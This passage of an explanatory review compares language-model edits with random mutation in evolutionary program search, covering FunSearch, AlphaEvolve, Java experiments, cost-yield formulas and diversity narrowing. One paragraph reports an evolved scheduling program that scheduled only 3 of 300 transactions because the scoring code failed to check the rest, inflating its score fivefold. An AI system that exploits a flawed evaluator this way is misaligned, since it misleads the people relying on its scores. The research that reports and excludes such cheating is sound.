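Once the model has changed `c1` back to `b1`, it is very likely to change `c2` back to `b2`, so the later factors are close to 1. Correcting the names didn't help much with the fifth bug, which was of a different kind.

In a second test, the researchers changed plus signs to minus signs in a function that computes $ax^2 + bx + c$. Adding a second bug sharply reduced the random operator's success rate but did not affect the diff model's.

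These tests favoured the model in some ways. Random mutation couldn't use the comment describing what the parity function should do, or the message "Fixed bugs". The correct programs were also ones a programmer would expect. The results therefore show that a model can make coordinated changes toward familiar code, which is easier than discovering an unfamiliar algorithm. But if the model can recognize the right combination of changes, a single edit could cross the kind of fitness valley that stalled the Darwinian search in Benito and colleagues' misleading problems.

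The paper's main experiment evolved Python programs that describe two-dimensional walking robots, a domain the model had not seen in its original training. Starting from simple hand-written designs, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs. Lehman and colleagues also trained the diff model further on successful changes, so the variation operator itself could improve.

### Edits to real Java programs

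*Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2025) compared model edits with random ones in five widely used Java projects. Each kind of operator produced 1,000 edits per project, all in the methods that used the most processor time. The random operator copied, deleted, replaced or swapped statements. The language models, from around the start of 2024, received a block of code and had to write five alternative versions. The system used the first version it could read as Java.

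In four of the five projects, more than 800 of the random operator's 1,000 edits were valid Java. But fewer than half of those valid edits compiled, and fewer than a fifth passed the project's tests. With the best prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, an average of 821 edits were valid, 783 compiled and 774 passed the tests.

| Source of edits | Average share that passed all tests | Share of distinct edits, across projects and prompts |
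|---|---|---|
| Random statement changes | 12% | 78–94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 3–79% |
| Mistral, a mid-sized model | 31% | 56–100% |
| TinyDolphin, a small model | 7% | 74–100% |

The higher pass rate came with much more repetition. If repeated edits pass as often as others, GPT-3.5 Turbo's 774 passing edits would include about 390 different ones if half of all its edits were distinct, but only about 23 if 3% were. The larger figure is still over three times as many as random changes produced. Brownlee and colleagues counted two edits as different if their text differed at all, so some "distinct" edits may have done the same thing.

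An edit can pass the tests without changing what the program does. Some of the models' answers were just the original code, and others changed only its comments. In evolutionary terms, these are neutral mutations. The smaller models also failed in ways that random operators can't, such as producing code in another programming language or a reply that the task was impossible.

To see whether the edits made programs faster, the researchers ran a search that accepted an edit only if it passed the tests and reduced running time. In every project, a model's edits produced the largest improvement, which ranged from 69 milliseconds in Commons-Net, a networking library, to about 9.1 seconds in Karate, a testing tool. Mistral found the largest improvement in three projects and GPT-3.5 Turbo in two, although GPT-3.5 Turbo's edits passed the tests more than twice as often. An operator that breaks more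 programs can still find the best one if its working edits are more varied or more ambitious. These comparisons gave each operator the same number of edits but did not count the extra time the models took.

Newer models produce fewer unreadable programs. In the work on memory rules, which used a 2026 model with 35 billion parameters, about 100% of the validly formatted edits passed a syntax and import check. This check is much weaker than a project's full test suite, so the figure isn't comparable with the 77% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

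### Which edits raise the score

We can learn little about what the edits change from the share of offspring that work. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted more than 10,000 edits from 121 runs into nine types. They used a language model to label the edits and checked a sample of its labels against human labels. The runs used four systems and five models on mathematical and programming tasks, and each run had 100 cycles.

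The most common type was tuning numerical settings, such as a step size or the number of repetitions. Three less common types were the most likely to raise the score:

| Type of edit | Number of edits | Odds of raising the score, relative to other edits |
|---|---|---|
| Using an outside software library | 104 | 3.58 times |
| Making the code more efficient | 464 | 1.61 times |
| Changing the program's overall structure | 1,075 | 1.55 times |

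The figure for outside libraries is the least reliable, because it rests on few edits and its label was the only one that failed the check against human judgements. The types also overlap, since about two-thirds of the edits had more than one label. Still, the pattern means that a model can spend most of its edits on changes that are less likely to help.

An ordinary optimization program could do much of the numerical tuning. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and let an optimizer adjust their settings, using 24 evaluations per program. They compared 15 tuned programs with the final best score of the run each came from, and 13 matched or beat it.

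The models also undid earlier changes. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted, usually about five cycles earlier. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. A random operator would rarely restore a whole line. A model may do so because it tends to generate the same solutions, or because other programs in its prompt still contain the deleted code.

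The best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical tasks, and four on programming tasks. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues studied in detail, the lineage that evolved EQU took 111 mutational steps to do so. The tasks are too different to compare rates of progress, and the steps themselves differ because a single edit by a language model can replace a whole algorithm.

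Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best score in a run, and gave each one to a model ten more times. The resulting programs almost always ran but were almost never identical to the original. In the median case, they recovered 76% of its score. The prompt therefore made a good score fairly likely but left many details of the program to chance.

### A pull toward familiar code

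A language model gives high probability to edits that resemble the code in its training data, whether or not they suit the task. In an extreme case from the Java experiments, TinyDolphin received a fragment of Commons-Net and returned an entire class from the project's public code.

The familiar code that a language model proposes is often useful. When AlphaEvolve improved a program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices, it replaced a standard optimization method called Adam with AdamW, a popular variant, and added random noise to the search and penalties for very large numbers. These techniques are common in machine learning, so the language model could introduce them even though no program in the population contained them. Random changes to the text would be very unlikely to produce any of them.

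The same tendency can affect which solutions evolve. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that FunSearch tended to find symmetric solutions to mathematical problems, even though such solutions are rare. They attribute this partly to the model's bias toward code like that written by people, which traditional random operators lack. But symmetric solutions also need less code, and FunSearch is more likely to choose short programs as parents, so selection could have produced the same pattern. Having the model edit programs repeatedly without selection would help to distinguish its bias from the effect of selection.

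### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve and its successors

FunSearch used a frozen model, without the further training that Lehman and colleagues had given theirs. The model edited one function inside a fixed program. One task was to find large cap sets, which are collections of points on a grid with no three in a line. The fixed program added points one at a time, and the evolving function determined which to try first. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known, though only four of 140 runs succeeded.

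Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with occasional interesting ideas. Most of its suggestions improved only slightly on existing programs, and selection accumulated the gains. AlphaEvolve relied more heavily on the model:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model edits | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
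| What the prompt contains | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, results and background material |
| Which models write the edits | Small models trained on code | A mixture of Gemini 2.0 Flash and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro |
| Typical number of model outputs | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |

AlphaEvolve can also have a model write instructions for future prompts, and can evolve those instructions in a separate archive. Selection then changes part of the variation operator, although the language model stays the same.

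In its best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous method of this type, from 1969, needed 49. The changes to the search program took 15 mutations. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the kind of model that proposes its mutations, which cut the total training time by 1%.

Novikov and colleagues tested each component by removing or limiting it. On the matrix problem, results were worse without background material in the prompt, without evolving instructions, with only a small model, or when the model could edit just one function. They were also worse when every edit started from the original program, so the model needed accumulated selection to produce the full gains. Each test had only three runs per target.

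AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*). By then, other groups had modified almost every part of its cycle. GEPA gives the model plain-language lessons from earlier attempts. DeepEvolve, which *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes as an extension of AlphaEvolve, can also do research before writing an edit. ShinkaEvolve rejects children that are too similar to existing programs and learns during the run which of several language models to use. EvoX changes its search strategy as it runs.

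Two other systems guide the model differently. *Agentic Architect* (2026) applies the method to processor design. It includes feedback on hardware behavior in its prompts and enforces limits on a design's area and power use. TTT-Discover trains the model on the problem it is trying to solve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with AlphaEvolve, whose models keep the same weights throughout. TTT-Discover returns to Lehman and colleagues' idea of an operator that learns during the search.

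Systems differ in their models, budgets and starting programs, so it is hard to tell how much each addition contributes. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system with islands and interchangeable models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. It also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when all three had the same budget. Neither result shows which part of the operator was responsible.

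### Controlling the size of an edit

Researchers can set the mutation rate exactly in Avida, but with a language model they usually have to ask for the size of change they want. Lehman and colleagues chose among three commit messages at random, and 30% of the time they requested a "small change" to the robot program. Brownlee and colleagues showed models examples of small edits, but the models sometimes copied the examples into their answers instead of applying the same kind of change to the code.

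Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models*, tested whether models follow numerical instructions about how much code to change. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and the newer GPT-4o to improve an optimization program while changing 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of its code. They scored the models by taking the logarithm of the ratio of actual to requested change, squaring it, and averaging over many edits. An edit that changes exactly the requested amount scores zero, and changing twice the requested amount scores the same as changing half of it.

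GPT-3.5 Turbo changed a large share of the code no matter how much it was asked to change, and more detailed prompts did not help. GPT-4o came much closer to the requested amount, especially when that was 10% or less. It did best when the prompt gave the number of lines in the program and how many of them it could change. Both models were more likely to make extreme changes when the prompt gave no percentage.

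The researchers then varied the size of the edits they requested. They asked for a change to $\alpha$ lines with probability proportional to $\alpha^{-1.5}$, up to half the program. For a program of 100 lines, they would request a one-line change 43% of the time and a change of ten or more lines 16% of the time. Most edits would therefore refine the program, while occasional large ones could move it away from a local optimum.

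GPT-4o improved its programs faster with the best hand-written prompt for controlling edit size than with the original instruction to "refine or redesign" them. With a model-written prompt, it did no better than with the original instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly worse with either kind of prompt than with the original. This is only modest evidence that controlling edit size helps, because each condition had five runs and the baseline came from an earlier study.

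The output format can also limit how much of a program changes. A system that accepts only replacements for specific passages makes it easy to leave the rest of the program alone, while one that asks for a complete rewrite allows every line to change. But the amount of text changed can differ greatly from the effect on behaviour. In Hintze's experiments, inserting two characters stopped a model from ever mutating its offspring again. Renaming a variable throughout a program can change dozens of lines without affecting what the program does.

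## Whether directed edits speed up adaptation

A language model's edit takes far more computation than a random change, so a search that uses model edits can improve faster than one that uses random changes per generation or per program tested, but more slowly per token, dollar or hour.

The apparent advantage of a directed search can depend on whether it is measured in model calls or dollars. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes a search in which a language model tests one hypothesis after another, and reports a top-ranked result after 2,100 model calls. For comparison, it cites the two million programs that FunSearch generated for a single mathematical construction, about a thousand times as many. FunSearch's programs cost $800 to $1,400 altogether, or 0.04 to 0.07 cents each. The 2,100 calls would have cost the same in total at roughly 40 to 70 cents each.

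Claims about speed also tend to merge two questions: whether a model's edits do better than random mutations, and whether evolving programs with a model does better than asking the same model for many independent programs and keeping the best. A model's edits could easily beat random mutations even if evolution added nothing, because the model might write an equally good program from scratch.

### A formula for yield

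A simple way to compare two operators is to calculate how much improvement each one buys:

$$Y = \frac{p\,g}{c}$$

- $p$ is the chance that an edit raises the score.
- $g$ is the average gain when it does.
- $c$ is the cost of making and testing one edit, whether or not it helps.

The cost can be in any unit. If every edit counts as 1, the formula gives the yield per evaluation. With invented numbers, the two operators might compare as follows:

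| | Random mutation | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an edit helps | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Average gain when it helps | 1 point | 2 points |
| Expected gain per evaluation | 0.001 points | 0.2 points |
| Cost of writing an edit | Almost nothing | 1 cent |
| Cost of testing it | 0.001 cents | 0.001 cents |
| Edits per dollar | 100,000 | About 100 |
| Expected gain per dollar | 100 points | About 20 points |

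The model's edits produce 200 times more improvement per evaluation, but random mutation produces five times more per dollar. If a test costs 1 cent instead, a dollar buys 100 random edits with a total expected gain of 0.1 points, or 50 model edits with a total expected gain of 10 points. The model then does better on both measures.

In general, suppose a model's edit gains $R$ times as much per evaluation and costs $w$ to write, and that testing costs $t$ for either operator. The model gives the better return when

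$$t > \frac{w}{R-1}.$$

In the example, the threshold is 1/199 of a cent, or about 0.005 cents. The more each test costs, the more money the model saves by reducing wasted attempts. AlphaEvolve's tests can take hours, so it makes sense to use computation to choose what to test. By contrast, an Avida population can test thousands of programs in a few seconds.

The formula doesn't account for helpful edits usually becoming rarer as a program improves, so an operator that leads early may fall behind later. It also leaves out repeated edits, which use up evaluations without adding anything. This matters for models that often propose the same change. Counting only valid edits also omits the computation used on invalid ones. In *Mutation Without Variation*, for instance, the language model got up to five retries when it wrote an invalid program, and a step counted only after the model produced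 a valid one.

Average gain can also be the wrong target. Someone trying to beat a mathematical record needs one excellent program, however poor the others are. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) found in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* that adjusting a model's weights during a search often raised the average score of its programs while lowering the best score.

Training costs also complicate the comparison. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) points out that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot can suggest a program in seconds only because its underlying model, GPT-3, had already been trained, at an estimated cost of $4.3 million. The paper proposes giving genetic programming, which evolves programs with random operators, enough evaluations to match Copilot's total computation, including training. That is a reasonable way to compare the two technologies, but someone choosing between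 them today doesn't have to pay for the training again.

### Quantum codes and random edits

The clearest result in favour of random mutation comes from a search for quantum error-correcting codes. These codes protect the information in $k$ qubits, the units of quantum information, by spreading it over $n$ less reliable ones. A code's distance, $d$, is the number of qubits affected by the smallest error that can change the stored information undetected. A good code has both a high $k$ and a high $d$.

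In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) had language models edit a Python program that generates candidate codes. To see what the models contributed, the researchers compared the best edited programs with other kinds of search. They scored each by adding together the highest $k$ it found on each of eight grids.

| Search | Candidates evaluated | Score |
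|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 21,962 | 276 |
| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm that changed the codes directly | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm that edited generator programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language models, first run | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language models, second run | 15,690 | 464 |
| Language models, third run | 49,699 | 704 |

The genetic algorithm that edited programs used the same representation as the language models. It changed numbers and loop limits at random, and copied, removed, combined or reordered blocks of code. Averaged over five runs, it scored 47% higher than the best language-model run while using about a fifteenth as many evaluations.

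However, none of its codes had a distance above 2, which is enough to detect a single error but not to correct it. The score didn't depend on distance, so the algorithm could raise $k$ by giving up protection against errors. The language models' programs also produced codes with distances of 6 or more. On a common measure of quality, $kd^2/n$, their best code scored 8, or 12 counting one that turned out to be two copies of a known code side by side. Neither genetic algorithm found a code that scored above 4.

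Cruz-Benito and colleagues caution against strong conclusions in either direction. The algorithm that edited programs received no feedback about distance, so its search was not guided toward better-protected codes. The language models received distance estimates, but these were up to 12 times too high for some codes, so a faulty score guided their search. The budgets also differed. A fair comparison would give both methods the same accurate score and the same budget.

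The number of evaluations is also a poor measure of the number of edits, because one program can generate thousands of codes. The first language-model run had only 100 rounds of editing, which took five hours and cost about $15.

The search space may have helped the random operators. In the family of codes that these searches explored, every pair of three-term polynomials defines a valid code, so a random change always gives another code to test. Tierra's designer had to create a special language to get some of this tolerance for random changes.

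### Where random changes usually fail

Language models have the largest advantage when a useful edit requires several changes at once and most other edits break the program. In the experiment by Lehman and colleagues, for example, only the language model managed to repair programs with five bugs.

We can use the yield formula to estimate roughly where the advantage begins. Suppose that a random edit makes any particular correction with probability 1/20, that a model makes all the corrections together one time in ten, and that a model's edit takes 1,000 times as many resources to make and test. Each success by the model then takes as many resources as 10,000 random edits, on average. Random mutation needs an average of 8,000 attempts to make three corrections together, slightly fewer resources than the model uses, but 160,000 attempts to make four, which takes 16 times as many resources as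 the model. These numbers are also invented, and a real model would succeed less often as the number of corrections rose.

This advantage depends on the intermediate steps not raising the score. If each correction does raise it, random mutation can make the corrections one at a time, in about 20 attempts each. Four corrections would then take around 80 attempts instead of 160,000. The Avida experiments on EQU showed the same contrast.

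In experiments on real code and formulas, models mostly do better than random editing when both make the same number of edits, as in the Java experiments by Brownlee and colleagues. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes a system that evolves formulas to fit data. Replacing the model's edits with random ones, while keeping the rest of the search, made the formulas less accurate on both datasets tested, averaged over five runs. Neither comparison shows which kind of editing would work better for the same amount of money.

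Whether model-based searches beat standard evolutionary algorithms can depend on the task. *POETS* (2026) compares them on two problems. The standard algorithms overtook the model-based methods by 8,000 evaluations when designing quantum circuits, but did significantly worse when searching for proteins. This may be because random changes are more likely to ruin a protein than a circuit. The standard algorithms also needed people to design suitable mutation and crossover operations for the task, and a count of evaluations leaves out that work.

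### Where the advantage disappears

Language models help less when people have already reduced the problem to a list of settings. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) tested this on a program that trains a neural network and has 14 adjustable settings. Standard optimization methods consistently beat methods that relied on a language model alone, several of which did worse than choosing settings at random. The comparison didn't count the time the models took to respond, and including it would have widened the gap.

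Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, found a small advantage for models on a more open problem. Solving a least-squares problem means fitting a linear relationship to data so that the squared errors are as small as possible. They used ShinkaEvolve to search for faster solvers, running 200 generations per task. In one set of tasks, each search took about three hours and cost about $10.

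On one task, solvers evolved in ten of these searches were on average 5% faster than those from ten runs of an automatic tuner, which adjusted a solver's settings without a language model. The evolved solvers were about 40% faster than those from a second kind of tuner, which handled the long list of settings poorly.

The tuners depended on that list, which the researchers had built with extensive expert knowledge. With a narrower list from earlier work, neither tuner found a solver as fast as the evolved ones, and the first tuner couldn't beat the best existing solver. A language model can change parts of a program that nobody thought to list. The two methods also work well together, and in one case tuning an evolved solver made it another 1.11 times faster.

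A faster solver saves time overall only after enough uses to offset the time spent finding it. Pirazzini and Lange estimate that this takes between 500 and 70,000 uses, depending on the task and the solver being replaced.

The choice of language model also matters. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) concludes that performing a task well and improving other programs are distinct skills.

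### Evolution and independent sampling

The experiments so far compare methods that use a model with methods that don't. To test whether evolution itself helps, researchers have to use the same model in both methods. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with random search or repeated fresh starts on an equal budget.

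Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared evolutionary systems with two simpler methods. In independent sampling, the model writes many programs from the same prompt, and the best one is kept. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, then sees a random few of those that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, and writes another batch. Sequential sampling therefore has inheritance, but it selects only for programs that run until the final choice of the best one.

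| Task | Budget per method | Evolutionary system | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical problems | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | On 4 of 9 | On 6 of 9 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | AIDE | On 2 of 10 | On 6 of 10 |
| Ten hard optimization problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | On 8 of 10 | On 8 of 10 |

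On the mathematical problems, the simple methods took one to three hours and ShinkaEvolve took about ten. Independent programs can all run at once, while an evolutionary search has to wait for parents before it can produce their children. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because the experiments were expensive, so chance could have changed several of these results.

The competitions are better evidence that feedback helps. Independent sampling usually lost, even though the researchers let the model debug each program until it ran. Programs written in one attempt almost never worked, because the competition data contained details that the instructions didn't mention.

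A fourth experiment had the systems design agents to answer competition mathematics questions. When the researchers retested the winning agents, those from independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve did about equally well. Both did worse than a simple hand-written agent that asked a model the same question several times and took the most common answer. The search had scored each agent on only 90 answers, so it tended to select agents that had done well by chance.

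Gideoni and colleagues also found that how a problem was set up could matter more than the search method. On one mathematical problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods matched that result. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow more kinds of solution, all three reached 0.3482. With its usual expert hints in the prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs, compared with one of three without them, but the same hints made both simple methods worse.

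### Counting tokens instead of programs

Giving both methods the same number of programs can favour evolution, because its prompts include earlier programs and so are longer than prompts that contain only the task.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared the tokens needed to generate evolved and independent programs, using the logs of 600 runs. The runs used GPT-5 mini and covered three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 programs for each combination. An evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, including retries, and an independent one took 4,000 to 6,000. On average, the same number of tokens produced 5.7 times as many independent programs as evolved ones.

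The table gives evolution's best score divided by independent sampling's best score when both used the same number of tokens. A ratio of 1 means both had the same best score. The ranges cover the three evolutionary systems, and the last column gives results from the same test with another model.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that no three form a small triangle (the Heilbronn problem) | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
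| Packing circles in a square | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Planning data transfers | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling work for language models | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution beat independent sampling by more than 5% only on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues conclude that evolution's reported advantage is often an accounting artifact. However, comparing the methods at equal token counts instead of equal program counts lowered evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. Independent sampling gained little from the extra attempts because it had nearly stopped improving by then. The last doubling of samples raised its score by 0% to 3.6%, depending on the task.

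Removing programs that cheated made a bigger difference. In the transaction task, one system evolved a program that appeared to be five times as good as the best independent one. The program had scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scoring code hadn't checked for the rest. Once the researchers excluded such programs, the system's lead fell to 2%.

These ratios probably understate what evolution can do. The comparison had to stop when the independent samples ran out. By then, evolution had used only about a fifth of its logged budget, and its scores were still rising. The Gemini results show that the size of the lead depends on the model as well as the task.

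A small difference in score can also mean a large difference in speed. If independent sampling has levelled off 4% below evolution, it might need a huge number of extra samples to catch up. In circle packing, 4% is a big gap, since Beck and colleagues' best result was only about 0.005% better than AlphaEvolve's. To measure speed directly, researchers would have to fix a target score and count the tokens each method needs to reach it.

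### How much inheritance contributes

Evolution can beat independent sampling when children keep enough of what made their parents good. Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, show this with a simple mathematical model. Each solution is a number, which is also its score. A new solution comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An edit turns a parent with score $x$ into a child with score

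$$\mu x + \sigma Z,$$

where $\mu$ is the share of the parent's score that the child keeps on average, $Z$ is random noise from the same bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets how strong the noise is.

The best of $n$ independent solutions grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. This is very slow, because squaring the number of samples raises the best score by only about 41%. With edits, there are three cases:

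- If $\mu < 1$, children tend to fall back toward the average. The best score grows as $\sqrt{2\ln n}/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the smaller of 1 and $(1-\mu)/\sigma$. Editing can multiply the score by a constant, but progress still slows down in the same way.
- If $\mu = 1$, children keep their parent's score on average, and the best score grows in proportion to $n$.
- If $\mu > 1$, the edits tend to build on what is already there, and the best score grows exponentially.

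Scores in this model have no upper limit, but scores on real tasks often do. If independent samples already come close to the limit, evolution can add little. This fits Oved and colleagues' explanation of their results. They suggest that solutions to the Heilbronn problem can be improved through many successive steps, so editing a good program keeps improving it, while on the other tasks a new program is almost as good as an edited one.

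Pirazzini and Lange also tested whether inheriting earlier edits helps. On one least-squares task, 200 generations of evolution made the solver 1.71 times as fast as the starting version, while the best of 200 independent edits made it 1.48 times as fast. The evolved solver was therefore 1.16 times as fast as the best independent one. On a second task, the ratio was 1.15. Both methods produced the same number of programs, but the comparison didn't equalize tokens, so independent sampling may have had a smaller token budget.

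The researchers also split the 200 generations into several shorter searches. On the second task, the single long search beat two half-length searches by a factor of 1.23, so the half-length searches did worse than no inheritance. This irregular pattern suggests that chance explains part of the difference.

Building on earlier edits can help even without most of the components that evolutionary systems use. Beck and colleagues tested a method with no archive, islands or crossover. In each round, a language model writes 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, and the highest-scoring edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. They compared this with independent edits of the original program, using the same number of model outputs and three runs per method. Repeatedly editing the best program gave better results in circle packing and produced the best single result on a problem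 posed by Paul Erdős. The methods did not differ significantly on a third problem, about sums and differences of sets. The best circle packing took 14 rounds and less than five hours on eight processors, and slightly improved on the previous published record.

A larger comparison also found little benefit from elaborate designs. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) tested 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. No procedure was reliably best, and variants of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler alternatives.

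A search can combine evolution with independent sampling by running several lineages and keeping the best. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues examined how to divide a fixed number of programs between starting more lineages and running each one longer. With about 800 programs on one scheduling task, EvoX did best with four lineages of 196 programs each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 lineages of 22.

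The number of lineages could also change which system looked best. On the data-transfer task, EvoX came last of three systems when each had one lineage and first when each had 40. Many papers report only a single run, so they can rank the wrong system first. Since early progress tends to predict the final result, *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* suggests starting several kinds of search, stopping the weak ones early and giving their budget to the rest. In its tests, this did better than choosing one procedure at random or running them all to the end.

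## What directed edits do to diversity

Running several lineages helps only if they explore different programs. If one language model edits every lineage, they may keep returning to the same few forms. A chain of edits without selection can show how much of this narrowing comes from the model.

### Three hundred edits without selection

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky asked a language model to change a short program, then to change its own new version, and so on for 300 edits. They accepted every valid program, good or bad, so no score influenced how the program changed over time.

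The programs steer a simulated agent around a grid. They combine loops and if-statements with tests, such as whether there is a wall ahead, and actions, such as turning left. To separate structure from detail, the researchers reduced each program to a "skeleton", which keeps the loops and if-statements but replaces each specific test, direction and action with a general label. Two programs that differ only in whether the agent turns left or right have the same skeleton, so the number of different skeletons measures structural diversity.

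The first experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The researchers tried 50 wordings of the instruction on each of three starting programs, which gave 150 chains. For comparison, they ran another 150 chains with a standard genetic programming operator that replaces a random part of the program with a new, randomly generated one. They limited how deeply programs in the random chains could nest, because otherwise those chains could have found new forms just by growing.

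Each random chain visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons. The median model chain visited about 10 skeletons. 87% of the model chains visited fewer than 20, so over 93% of their edits led to a skeleton the chain had already visited. Most chains found their new skeletons in the first 50 to 100 edits and few after that.

The model chains could vary a great deal, even within one skeleton. For example, one skeleton takes one of two actions depending on a test, then repeats a third action until a second test succeeds. The language has four kinds of test, three directions and four actions, so 9,216 programs share this skeleton.

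Many chains instead repeated short cycles. In one, the model alternated between two programs for most of the 300 edits. In 120 further chains, cycles of programs averaged between three and six steps, depending on the prompt, and two-step cycles were common. Cycles of skeletons were even shorter, because the model often changed a detail and left the structure alone. Some chains stayed with a few similar programs for dozens of edits, jumped to a very different program, and then got stuck again.

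Generative models have also produced less varied output outside programming when they repeatedly reworked earlier output. Gurkan and colleagues cite one experiment in which models that kept paraphrasing a text ended up alternating between two versions. In another, 700 loops that alternated between generating a picture and describing it converged on 12 visual themes.

### Prompts and models that kept exploring

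One instruction made the model explore almost as widely as the random operator. The researchers repeated four of the instructions 30 times each from the same starting program:

| Instruction | Average number of programs | Average number of skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
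| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

Such wide exploration was rare. Only six of the 50 instructions in the first experiment averaged more than 30 skeletons across the three starting programs.

The wording of the instructions may explain some of the narrowing, since a model told to make a small change has little reason to alter the program's structure. But 300 small changes can still lead a long way from the starting program, and the effects of wording were hard to predict. Five instructions that asked for slight, minor or small changes each produced only four programs from the smallest starting program, while one that asked for "minor but meaningful" changes produced 41. Two others that explicitly asked for changes to the program's structure produced 28 and 124.

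Diversity also depended on the model. The researchers tested seven models or settings with the same four instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs in a chain, all with the same skeleton. With reasoning switched on, so that it wrote out intermediate working before answering, GPT-5 Mini produced as many as 301 programs with 225 skeletons, more than the random operator did. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also explored more with reasoning than without it, under all four instructions.

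The experiment doesn't show why reasoning helps. It may help because the model's reasoning differs each time, so the same program can lead to different edits. There is also less evidence about models than about prompts, because each combination of model and instruction had only one chain. A single chain can be unrepresentative, as when the "exploratory" instruction produced 86 skeletons in its first chain from the medium-sized program but averaged 140 over 30 further chains. Still, systems that use reasoning models may narrow much less than the median chain suggests.

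All the programs were in a small language made for the experiment. Models have seen far more Python, which could give them either more forms to choose from or stronger habits when they write it. The experiment also measured the programs' structure without running them. Programs with the same skeleton can behave very differently, and some of the random operator's 143 skeletons may have done the same thing as others, or nothing useful.

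### Iterated learning as an explanation

Research on how languages change suggests why repeated edits might settle on a few forms. In iterated learning, each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's sentences, then produces sentences for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied learners that follow Bayes' rule:

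$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

- $h$ is a possible language, and $d$ is the set of sentences the learner hears.
- $P(h)$ is the prior, the probability the learner gives to that language before hearing anything.
- $P(d \mid h)$ is the probability that a speaker of $h$ would produce those sentences.
- $P(d)$ is the overall probability of the sentences, averaged over all languages according to the prior.

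Suppose each learner chooses a language at random with the probabilities $P(h \mid d)$. If the current speaker's language follows the prior distribution, then the sentences follow $P(d)$, and the next learner chooses language $h$ with probability

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h).$$

The prior distribution therefore reproduces itself. A chain that starts from any other distribution moves toward it, as long as every language can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't cycle in a fixed pattern. The influence of the first speaker's language fades, while the prior affects every learner. Griffiths and Kalish found that in a large population where no language gives its speakers an advantage, the share of people who speak each language likewise approaches that language's prior probability.

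For programs, the language model takes the place of the learners, and its training gives it a kind of prior over code. Suppose a program can take only two forms, A and B. Let $q_{BA}$ be the chance that an edit turns B into A, and $q_{AB}$ the chance that an edit turns A into B. In the long run, the chain has form A for a fraction

$$\frac{q_{BA}}{q_{BA}+q_{AB}}$$

of the time. If these chances are 18% and 2%, the program has form A 90% of the time, whichever form it started with.

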